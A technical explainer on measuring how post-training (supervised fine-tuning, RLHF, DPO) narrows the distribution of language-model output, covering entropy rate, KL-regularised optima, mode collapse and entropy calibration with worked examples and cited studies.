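# Detecting distributional distortion from post-training through the entropy rate of generated text

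## Entropy rate, post-training and what distortion means

The entropy rate of a source of text is the average amount of new information in each symbol, given everything before it. The more predictable the source, the lower its rate. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon estimated the rate for ordinary literary English at about one bit per letter. A large language model is also a source of text, so it has an entropy rate.

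Developers first train language models to predict text, then post-train them to give the answers people prefer. After post-training, a model may still write every sentence fluently but produce a narrower range of long texts, or organise them differently. Reading a few sentences would not reveal this change. Entropy rate is a natural measure to try because it describes long stretches of text, but it is easy to compute the wrong version of it or compare the right version with the wrong baseline.

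### Base models and tuned models

A base model is the product of the first phase of training, on billions or trillions of examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI capabilities and risks, describes the main techniques used after that phase. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on chosen datasets, such as questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or from an automatic check of whether a mathematical answer or a program is correct. A tuned model is the result of applying any sequence of these techniques to a base model.

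The stages usually come in a certain order. According to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, developers commonly begin with supervised fine-tuning and then use preference data to reweight behaviour that the model can already produce. Olmo 3, a family of models with published weights and training data, is a concrete case. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, list what went into its "Think" version: a base model trained mainly on 6 trillion tokens, then about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, then about 200,000 preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. (A token is the unit a model reads and writes, a word or a piece of one.)

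A language model gives a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying these together gives a probability for a whole text of $T$ tokens:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A language model defines a probability distribution over whole texts, even though it generates one token at a time. The probability of a text is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens, so small changes to them compound. If post-training multiplies the probability of every token in a 1,000-token text by 1.01, the text becomes about 21,000 times as likely.

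### Surprisal, entropy and entropy rate

The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Using base 2 gives surprisal in bits, so a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits. The sum of the surprisals in a text is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole text.

Entropy is the surprisal to expect on average when the text really does come from the distribution $P$:

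$$H(P)=-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x).$$

Block entropy, $H_n$, is the same quantity for passages of $n$ symbols. The entropy rate is what remains per symbol as the passages grow:

$$h=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{H_n}{n}=\lim_{n\to\infty}\left(H_n-H_{n-1}\right).$$

The two limits agree when the source is stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change along the text. Dębowski (2016) informally describes $h$ as the average number of yes/no questions that someone who knows the language needs to ask to guess the next letter, given all the previous letters. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses $H/T$ as the entropy rate for texts of a fixed length $T$.

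A toy source shows why the conditioning matters. It emits A or B. The first symbol is a fair coin flip, and each later symbol repeats the one before it with probability 0.9. Someone who only counts letters finds as many As as Bs and reports 1 bit per symbol. But anyone who has seen the last symbol can guess the next one quite well, and the real rate is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.469\text{ bits}.$$

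A block of $n$ symbols has an entropy of $H_n = 1+0.469(n-1)$ bits. The difference $H_n-H_{n-1}$ equals the entropy rate, 0.469 bits, from $n=2$ onward. The average per symbol converges more slowly and is 0.522 bits at $n=10$ and 0.474 at $n=100$. In human language, the difference also takes longer to converge, because dependencies run much further than one symbol back.

Two more quantities describe what happens when one distribution predicts text from another. If the text comes from $P$ and the predictor is $Q$, the average surprisal per symbol is the cross-entropy. When $P$ is human text and $Q$ is a model, this is the model's log loss. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra surprisal paid for using $Q$ in place of $P$:

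$$\mathrm{CE}(P,Q)=-\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\log_2 Q(x),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Since $-\log Q$ equals $-\log P$ plus $\log(P/Q)$, averaging over texts from $P$ gives

$$\mathrm{CE}(P,Q)=\frac{H(P)}{T}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}{T}.$$

Cross-entropy is entropy plus KL divergence. The divergence is never negative, so a model's log loss is at least the entropy per symbol of the text it predicts.

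The divergence depends on which distribution generated the text and which one scores it. If a predictor built for coin flips scores long texts from the sticky source, its average log loss is 1 bit per symbol, of which 0.469 is unavoidable and 0.531 is divergence. If a predictor built for the sticky source scores coin flips, its loss is about 1.737 bits per symbol, of which 1 is unavoidable and 0.737 is divergence.

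### Three quantities called the entropy of generated text

Researchers use the phrase "entropy of generated text" for at least three things.

One version of the entropy rate is the model's entropy under its own probabilities, estimated by sampling texts from the model and averaging the surprisal that the same model assigns to them. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) uses this version to compare a model's entropy with its log loss on human text, a comparison known as entropy calibration. This estimate requires access to the probabilities that actually produced the text. Lowering the sampling temperature, for example, shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, which creates a different distribution with a different entropy.

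Another measure is the surprisal of the text under a separate scoring model. By the identity above, this equals the entropy of the source plus its divergence from the scoring model, so a change in surprisal could come from either term or both. For example, post-training might make a model's answers more uniform but also give them a style to which the scoring model assigns low probability. Surprisal could then rise while entropy fell.

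The third is an estimate from the characters or words alone, without a language model. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports 0.74 bits per character for long prose by OpenAI's GPT-5, against 0.77 for human books from Project Gutenberg, after reducing both to 26 letters and a space. In *Entropy in Large Language Models*, Scharringhausen (2026) found an entropy of 0.618 for essays from 18 models at temperatures up to 1.0, against 0.716 for written and 1.255 for spoken English in a corpus of American English.

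The second set of figures, from Scharringhausen, needs caution. He gives them in bits per word, which would put written English several times below Shannon's estimate. His calculation uses an alphabet of about 45 letters, digits and signs, so the true unit may be the character. He also concedes that his texts are too short for the contexts he uses, and at the highest temperature his curve fit produced negative entropies, which are impossible. Both works compare models with people, but neither compares a tuned model with its own base model, so their results cannot show whether post-training caused any difference they found.

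A model's entropy on human text is easy to confuse with these quantities. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) ran four models over real English and recorded the entropy of the next-token distribution and the surprisal of the actual next token at each position. With long contexts, the two averages agreed closely for three of the models. For Qwen3 8B, the average entropy was systematically lower than the average surprisal, so the model was overconfident. These results concern predictions about human text and do not directly show what the models would write when continuing their own output.

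### One text and many texts

Suppose a model answers every request for a story with one of 16 fixed, well-written stories, each 1,000 words long and equally likely. Its output has an entropy of $\log_2 16=4$ bits per story, or 0.004 bits per word, which is almost no variety. Yet each story read alone looks as rich as human prose. A scoring model that was not trained on the stories will give them ordinary surprisals, and an entropy estimate from the characters of a single story will also be ordinary.

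If a model chose evenly among 16 fixed stories, its own probabilities would show 4 bits of uncertainty in the opening words, before the choice of story is settled, and none afterwards. The repetition would also show up in a large sample. Each story would appear about 62 times in a thousand answers, and a text-only method could detect this if it searched for repeats across stories as well as inside them.

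Within-text variation is how unpredictable one text is from start to end. Across-sample diversity is how much separate answers differ from one another. The story model has plenty of within-text variation and hardly any across-sample diversity. The opposite is true of a model that picks one of 65,536 words at random and writes it 1,000 times. Its texts are worthless, yet it has 16 bits of entropy per text, four times as much as the story model.

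Some real tuned models also lose variety, though less severely than a model that recites only 16 stories. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had base and tuned versions of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story on eight attributes, including genre, location and the main character's name, and the researchers computed the entropy of the labels. Stories became more varied as base models got larger, but less varied as tuned models did. Asking a tuned model for several different stories at once increased variety but did not close the gap with the base models.

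Measures of variety can move in opposite directions on the same stories. When Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each creative-writing prompt from the base and Think versions of Olmo 3, the Think version's wording was more varied but its stories were more alike. Their index of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the Think version, while the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

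### Distortion relative to what

A distribution is distorted only relative to a reference distribution. Here the reference could be human text, the base model or the distribution the developer wanted, and post-training can move a model closer to one of these while moving it further from another.

The entropy rate of human text has been measured since Shannon, who began with letter counts. Single-letter frequencies gave him 4.14 bits per letter, pairs 3.56 and triples about 3.3. To use longer context, he had a person guess a passage letter by letter and recorded how many attempts each letter took. These counts hold the same information as the passage, since someone who guessed identically could rebuild the text from them. With about 100 letters of context, the first guess was right 80 times in 100, and Shannon derived lower and upper bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Language models give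 similar estimates. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a log loss of 2.56 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which is roughly 1 bit per character at three to four characters per token.

None of these numbers is strictly the entropy rate, because surprisal may only reach its limit at much longer contexts. Scheibner and colleagues found that surprisal on web text was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of a floor, while surprisal on poetry seemed to level out. Comparisons of human and generated text therefore have to match both length and genre.

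A related idea concerns how information is spread along a document. In 2002 Genzel and Charniak, in *Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, proposed that the entropy of the next word, given everything before it, stays constant on average from the start of a text to its end, as it should if writers communicate efficiently. They had no model good enough to test this directly, so they split the quantity in two:

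$$H(X\mid C,L)=H(X\mid L)-I(X;C\mid L).$$

Here $X$ is the next word, $L$ is the part of the sentence already written, $C$ is all the earlier sentences, and $I$ is the information that $C$ adds about $X$. $I$ should grow as the text goes on. If it does and the left-hand side is constant, the entropy of a sentence taken out of context must rise with its position in the document. Newspaper articles showed this rise.

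The rise is necessary for constancy but does not establish it, as Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023), in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, pointed out. They repeated the test with GPT-2, which can use the earlier sentences, and found no clear evidence of constancy. Surprisal dropped sharply at the beginning of documents. After that its course depended on the corpus, though the broad pattern was flat or slightly declining. (In this line of work "entropy rate" means the trend across positions in a document, which is different from the limit defined above.)

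Cao and colleagues cite both papers in support of constancy, and their own curves for human text are flat or slightly falling. But they gave each model 128 tokens of the document before they started measuring, which probably skips much of the steep part. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that human text is roughly steady once a document is under way.

The base model is the better reference for isolating the effect of post-training, since it shares the tuned model's architecture and pre-training data. However, its output differs from human writing. Cao and colleagues found that the entropy of base models climbs as they generate, well above their log loss on human text, and that instruction tuning lowers it. A fall in entropy after post-training can therefore bring a model further from its base model but, by this one measure, closer to human text. A shortfall in entropy or diversity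 relative to human text can also have causes other than post-training. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that continuations by three families of open models covered a smaller measured range than the real continuations in the training data under every sampling method tested. The sampling method or the earlier training could contribute to such a gap.

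Then there is what the developer wanted, which was presumably not the base model. A base model asked a question may ramble, answer wrongly or reply with more questions. Removing that behaviour narrows the distribution, and few people would object. Springer and colleagues try to separate the wanted change from the unwanted one by splitting the tuned distribution into a choice of meaning (topic, intent, plot) and a choice of words for that meaning. For a given prompt, the probability of a response $r$ is then a sum over the possible meanings $m$:

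$$P_{\text{tuned}}(r)=\sum_{m} M(m)\,W(r\mid m).$$

Here $M$ is the spread of meanings and $W$ is how the model expresses each one. They argue that post-training should change $W$ and often leave $M$ as it was in pre-training. This is a view about what developers ought to want, and it allows exceptions. For example, a developer who wants a model to stop giving dangerous instructions wants the spread of meanings to shrink.

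When answers can be marked right or wrong, researchers can measure how much of the lost diversity came from errors disappearing. Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of diversity among all answers with the loss among correct answers only. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, 83 per cent of the loss remained when they looked only at correct answers. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, 38 per cent remained, so most of the loss there came from errors disappearing. Stories and essays have no answer key, so the same calculation would require someone to judge which of the lost ones were worth keeping.

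## How preference tuning changes the probabilities of whole texts

Preference tuning usually scores whole replies. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers train a reward model to predict which answer raters will choose, then train the language model to raise its average reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without any other constraint, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from a reference model.

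### The optimum of the penalised objective

For a single prompt, training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward of a complete text $y$ and $\beta$ sets the price of divergence. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is often one that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, though the examples below use a base model for simplicity. Logarithms here are natural, so the divergence is in nats.

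Writing out the divergence puts everything inside one average:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator does not sum to one over all texts. Dividing it by its sum, $Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$, gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

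$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. The tuned probability of a text is its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant factor. If one text's reward is higher than another's by $\beta$, tuning multiplies its probability relative to the other by $e$, or about 2.7. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s.

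Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same distribution without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula above for the reward, which gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. They then assumed that the chance of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference in reward, through the logistic function $\sigma$. Both answers share the same $Z$, so it cancels:

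$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right).$$

DPO adjusts the model until this formula predicts the raters' choices as well as possible. The result matches the optimum exactly only in theory, because a real dataset contains a limited number of pairs and the loss does not directly determine the probability of any text outside them.

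Supervised fine-tuning instead minimises the model's average surprisal on a set of chosen replies, which is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\pi)$. It uses no reward, and the base model is only the starting point. With perfect training, the model would reproduce the distribution of the dataset, however narrow or broad that is.

### Why this is not a change of temperature

Sampling temperature acts on one position at a time, raising each next-token probability to a power and rescaling. The optimum of preference tuning also has a token-by-token form, which *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) sets out:

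$$\pi^*(y_t\mid y_{<t})\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,e^{Q(y_{\le t})/\beta},\qquad Q(y_{\le t})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid y_{\le t}\right].$$

The expectation is taken over every way the reference model might finish the text, so an unlikely token can gain probability because of what tends to follow it.

Sharpening the distribution over whole texts and sharpening each next-token distribution can change a text's probability in opposite directions. Suppose a reply starts with A (probability 0.6) or B (probability 0.4), and A leads to 100 equally likely endings while B leads to only one. Each text starting with A has probability 0.006, and the one starting with B has probability 0.4. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts and rescaling raises B's share from 40 to 98 per cent. Squaring and rescaling the next-token probabilities, which is equivalent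 to sampling at a temperature of 0.5, lowers B's share to 31 per cent.

Actual training may fall between the two. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) considers a common method that improves each next-token distribution separately, and shows that the product of the token-level targets equals the whole-reply target only under a special condition on their normalising constants. The penalty can also differ. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), a sequence-level penalty counts the divergence at all later positions against each token, while a token-level penalty counts only the divergence at the token's own position.

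### A bound on divergence that ignores length

At the optimum, $J(\pi^*)=\beta\log Z$. Rearranging gives the total divergence from the reference model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}{\beta}-\log Z\;\le\;\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\beta}.$$

The inequality holds because the average reward is at most $r_{\max}$ and $Z$, an average of $e^{r/\beta}$, is at least $e^{r_{\min}/\beta}$. The bound does not depend on the length of the text. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, it is 10 nats, or about 14.4 bits, for the whole reply. By the chain rule, which *Sparse but Critical* (2026) spells out, the total divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. The average per token in a 1,000-token reply is therefore at most about 0.014 bits.

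This guarantee holds only if the reward is bounded, which a learned reward model does not ensure, and is a single score for the whole reply. If each step has its own reward, the range of the total reward grows with the reply's length. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a two-action example in which each use of the rewarded action multiplies the probability ratio by the same factor, so the ratio has no upper limit. Training must also use the penalty, and *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book's course on preference tuning notes that some reinforcement learning on checkable answers omits it. The bound is relative to the reference model, so it does not limit changes made earlier by supervised fine-tuning.

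### A small divergence can remove most of the entropy

Even where the bound holds, it does not protect the entropy rate. Consider a base model with two kinds of reply, or modes. With probability 1 per cent it writes in a template-like style with 0.3 bits of entropy per token, and with probability 99 per cent it writes ordinary prose with 3 bits per token. The two kinds never overlap. For replies of 1,000 tokens, the total entropy is the uncertainty about the mode (0.08 bits) plus the weighted average of the entropies within each mode:

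$$0.08+0.01\times300+0.99\times3{,}000\approx2{,}973\text{ bits}.$$

Now suppose preference tuning reverses the weights and leaves each mode unchanged inside. The entropy becomes

$$0.08+0.99\times300+0.01\times3{,}000\approx327\text{ bits},$$

while the divergence from the base model is only

$$0.99\log_2\frac{0.99}{0.01}+0.01\log_2\frac{0.01}{0.99}\approx6.5\text{ bits}.$$

The reply has lost 89 per cent of its entropy, though the divergence is only 0.0065 bits per token. Reversing the weights multiplies the odds of the template by $99^2=9{,}801$, which takes a modest reward lead of $\beta\ln 9{,}801$, or 0.92 at $\beta=0.1$. In a reply of 10,000 tokens, the total divergence would still be 6.5 bits, but the loss of entropy would be ten times as large.

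All of the divergence between the base and tuned models comes from the opening tokens, before the mode is determined. After that, the two models give identical next-token probabilities for the same text, so comparing them position by position would show almost no change.

Making the prose itself more predictable would require a much larger divergence from the base model. If the base model spreads its prose evenly over $2^{3{,}000}$ texts, confining it to $2^{300}$ of them produces a divergence of 2,700 bits. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes the general point that systematic change at a constant fraction of positions produces a divergence that grows with length.

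The tuned model's entropy equals the surprisal of its replies under the reference model, minus the divergence, as shown in the previous section. If the divergence is only a few bits, the entropy and surprisal are nearly equal, so a tuned model that has lost much of its entropy must be writing text that was already predictable under the reference model. Real base models do seem to contain modes of such predictable text, since giving one the first words of a tuned model's reply can make its own continuation more predictable.

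### The trade-off between probability and quality

The same formula has a consequence for large collections of generated text. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, took the logarithm of both sides, which gives

$$\log\pi^*(y)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-\log Z.$$

In a large sample from the tuned model, the average of the left-hand side is close to minus the model's entropy, which is a constant. The average log-probability under the reference model plus the average reward divided by $\beta$ is therefore also nearly constant, so a sample with a higher average reward has a lower average log-probability under the reference model. The theorem is probabilistic, and the chance of missing the constant by more than a chosen margin shrinks in proportion to one over the number of texts.

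To test this, Tan and colleagues sampled replies from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model tuned with RLHF. They used 25 combinations of temperature and sampling method, with 2,000 replies for each. They then resampled the replies into large collections, with a correction meant to recover the tuned model's own distribution. Average log-probability and average reward had a correlation of −0.93 across collections, but the rank correlation across individual replies was +0.38. This kind of reversal when data are grouped is called Simpson's paradox.

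The theory is sound, but the experiment supports it less strongly than the correlation of −0.93 suggests. If the correction had worked perfectly, all 25 settings would have converged on the same averages and there would have been no trend. The spread must come from the limited pools of replies and from truncation, which removes texts that resampling cannot recover. The trade-off also does not imply that raters dislike probable text, since it would hold even if they liked it. The positive correlation for single replies suggests that the reward model did give probable text higher scores. In 2025, two groups used the same tilting formula to explain why tuned models repeat themselves.

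### What causes the narrowing

One of those groups blames the objective. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two texts under the optimum:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.001$, a value they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better text $e^{100}$ times as likely, or more than $10^{43}$ times. With $\beta=0.1$, the same gap makes it only 2.7 times as likely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same optimum, arguing that the penalty prevents collapse because every possible output keeps some probability. Both statements are true, but a text with probability $10^{-43}$ will never appear in practice. Whether the objective narrows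 a model depends on how large the reward gaps are relative to $\beta$.

When two texts receive equal rewards, the second term vanishes and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by rewarding Qwen2.5-3B equally for answering "1" or "2". All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, mostly "1", which the base model already favoured. This result does not fully fit their explanation, because the optimum should have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extreme, training pushed the model past the optimum.

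Others look for the cause in that process. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts it. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues blame the direction of the divergence that training minimises, which lets a model match some high-probability regions of the target and neglect others. GX-Chen and colleagues answer that this happens when a model is too inflexible to fit the whole target, and that a flexible model can cover all of these regions.

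The effect was small on a more realistic task. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward and then gave it creative questions. Training with two standard algorithms lowered the diversity of meaning in its answers from 0.220 to about 0.19, but the number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed.

The other 2025 explanation concerns the raters. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that people favour familiar text even when it is no better, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward as true usefulness plus a bonus for text that a base model finds likely:

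$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

Putting this into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Among equally useful replies, any positive $\alpha$ sharpens the distribution of whole texts, as squaring did in the example with A and B. One estimate of $\alpha$ comes from 6,874 pairs of replies in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, where both replies in each pair had the same correctness score. Helpfulness ratings rose with likelihood, giving $\alpha=0.57$ with one base model and 0.65 with another. This is good evidence that raters favour likely text, but weaker evidence that they are biased towards it, because equally correct replies can still differ in clarity or completeness.

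The formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply, but the estimate of $\alpha$ used per-token log-likelihoods. If an $\alpha$ of 0.57 applies to whole replies, the exponent at $\beta=0.1$ is 6.7, and the length-free bound no longer applies because the bonus grows with length. If the bonus instead depends on the average log-probability per token, the exponent for a 1,000-token reply is only about 1.006. Even this exponent has a large effect in the two-mode model, where the template's average log-probability is 1.87 nats per token higher. That difference adds about 1.07 to the template's reward if the reward has the same scale as the ratings, which multiplies the template's odds by roughly 43,000 and raises its share from 1 per cent to more than 99.

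Errors in the reward are a third candidate. If a reward model overrates some style, training will favour that style, which is called reward over-optimisation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, argue that the penalty does not fix heavy-tailed errors, in which a few texts receive enormous undeserved scores. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which, at a given divergence, an explicit penalty produced more measured reward than early stopping but no more true reward. Neither result is about diversity, and Korbak and colleagues' argument shows that a model can collapse without any error in the reward. Errors help determine which texts gain probability, and how much they gain depends on $\beta$ and the size of the reward gaps.

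Narrow fine-tuning data can narrow a model's output without any reward. In the clearest case, Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern involving a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data, as *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) recounts. Narrowness can also spread from one developer's models to another's. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, notes that models trained on ChatGPT's output pick up its habits even without RLHF of their own.

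These causes can act together, and their importance probably varies between models. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some model families lose diversity mainly during supervised fine-tuning and others mainly during DPO, and on some datasets model outputs are more varied than the human data they should match.

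## Comparing a model's entropy with its loss on human text

A model's entropy on its own text means little without a figure to compare it with, such as the same model's log loss on human text. Braverman and colleagues introduced this comparison in 2019 and found that the two figures differed greatly for the best models of the time. Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 on much larger models, including tuned ones.

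### Definition and measurement

Let $p$ be the distribution of human text and $q$ the model. At position $t$, the model's entropy and its log loss are

$$H_t=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[-\log q(y_t\mid y_{<t})],\qquad L_t=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[-\log q(y_t\mid y_{<t})].$$

The same model scores the text in both cases, and only the source of the text differs. The entropy calibration error at position $t$ is $H_t-L_t$. The total error is the sum over positions, and the average error per step is the total divided by the length $T$. A model is entropy calibrated if the total is zero. A positive error means too much entropy, and a negative error means too little.

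To measure a model's entropy and its loss on human text, researchers cut human documents after a fixed opening. They have the model continue each opening, sampling from its full distribution at temperature 1, and then run it over the human continuation. In both cases they record the surprisal of every token. Averaging over documents at each position gives one curve for the model's text and one for the human text, and the gap between the curves is the error.

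The name comes from forecasting. If a forecaster's predicted chance of rain averages 30 per cent over a year, it should rain on about 30 per cent of days. Weather drawn at random from the forecasts should then have, on average, as many wet days as the real weather. Likewise, text drawn from the model should have the same average surprisal under the model as human text.

This comparison uses only averages, so large errors in opposite directions can cancel. When Cao and colleagues had the base model Qwen2.5-14B continue Wikipedia articles, its excerpts ranged from 0.07 nats per token, for an apparently memorised article about an episode of *The Office*, to 7.6 nats, for garbled symbols. The readable, original excerpts were at about 2.5 nats.

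A perfectly calibrated model can still write nonsense, as does one that draws each word independently according to its frequency in human text. The calibration error is therefore useful only alongside the log loss.

### How a small error grows

Braverman and colleagues reported their measurements as perplexities. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal and can be read as the effective number of equally likely next words.

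| Model | Training text | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | Web pages | 23.7 | 61.2 |

For GPT-2, this is a rise from about 4.6 to 5.9 bits per token. The figures in the last column describe the entropy at the 700th step, based on more than 500 generations per model, each starting from real text. OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training or validation data, so *New York Times* articles served as its human text.

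The usual explanation is error accumulation. A model is trained to predict the next token of real text, but during generation its context includes its own output, so a slightly odd token becomes part of the context for the next one. This fits Scheibner and colleagues' finding that most of the models they tested were not too uncertain when predicting real English text.

Braverman and colleagues also proved a bound on how large the error can become. Suppose the KL divergence of the model from human text is at most $\varepsilon$ nats per token, or $T\varepsilon$ in total. Pinsker's inequality implies that if a quantity never exceeds $B$, its averages under the two distributions differ by at most $B\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The quantity here is the surprisal of the whole text. To keep it bounded, they mix a share $\varepsilon$ of uniformly random text into the model, which limits the surprisal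 to $T\log M+\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for a vocabulary of $M$ words. Dividing by $T$ gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\left|\sum_t(H_t-L_t)\right|\le\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\log M+\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right).$$

The square root grows with the length of the text and is about 4.5 at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $T=1{,}000$. Entropy per token cannot exceed $\log M$, so the bound rules out nothing at these values. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates the bound for the total error and also concludes that, in the worst case, a small loss gives little control over what a model generates.

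Braverman and colleagues give an example in which such errors do happen, which a loose bound alone would not prove. A model writes exactly like a human, except that at each step it has a $1/T$ chance of switching permanently to random words. With $T=1{,}000$, a vocabulary of 50,000 words and human text with an entropy of 3 bits per word, this flaw adds only about 0.0014 bits per word to the log loss, because human text never switches. But 63 per cent of the texts the model generates have switched by the thousandth word, where the average entropy is about 11 bits. Over the whole text, the average entropy is about 7.6 bits per word, against a log loss of 3.0.

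### Repairs that keep the log loss low

In theory, a single parameter is enough to remove the error. Braverman and colleagues raise the probability of every whole text to a power and rescale:

$$q_\lambda(y)=\frac{q(y)^{1+\lambda}}{Z_\lambda},\qquad Z_\lambda=\sum_y q(y)^{1+\lambda}.$$

They then choose the $\lambda$ that minimises the log loss on human text. The total log loss of the new model is

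$$(1+\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[-\log q(y)]+\log Z_\lambda,$$

and its slope with respect to $\lambda$ is zero when

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[-\log q(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{q_\lambda}[-\log q(y)].$$

At that point, human text and the new model's text have the same average surprisal under the old model. The new model's entropy is $1+\lambda$ times the right-hand side plus $\log Z_\lambda$, so it equals the log loss and the new model is calibrated. The repair also cannot raise the log loss, because $\lambda=0$ gives back the original model.

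The obstacle is $Z_\lambda$, which is a sum over every possible text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 1,024 positions give about $10^{4{,}812}$ texts. Lowering the ordinary sampling temperature is easy, but it isn't a substitute, as the example with A and B in the previous section showed.

Braverman and colleagues therefore tried a one-step lookahead approximation. For each candidate token, it computes the entropy of the next-token distribution that would follow, and it lowers the probability of tokens that lead to high entropy. This reduced the perplexity of the Penn Treebank model's long generations by almost 20 points, more than half of the excess in the table.

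Cao and colleagues extend the idea to the whole remaining text. Their rule is

$$q_\lambda(y_t\mid y_{<t})\propto\exp\{(1+\lambda_t)\log q(y_t\mid y_{<t})-\lambda_t F(y_{\le t})\},$$

where $F$ is the future entropy, the model's total entropy over everything it has still to write. A likely token loses probability if the text tends to fall apart after it. They show that this rule is a first-order approximation to the global repair.

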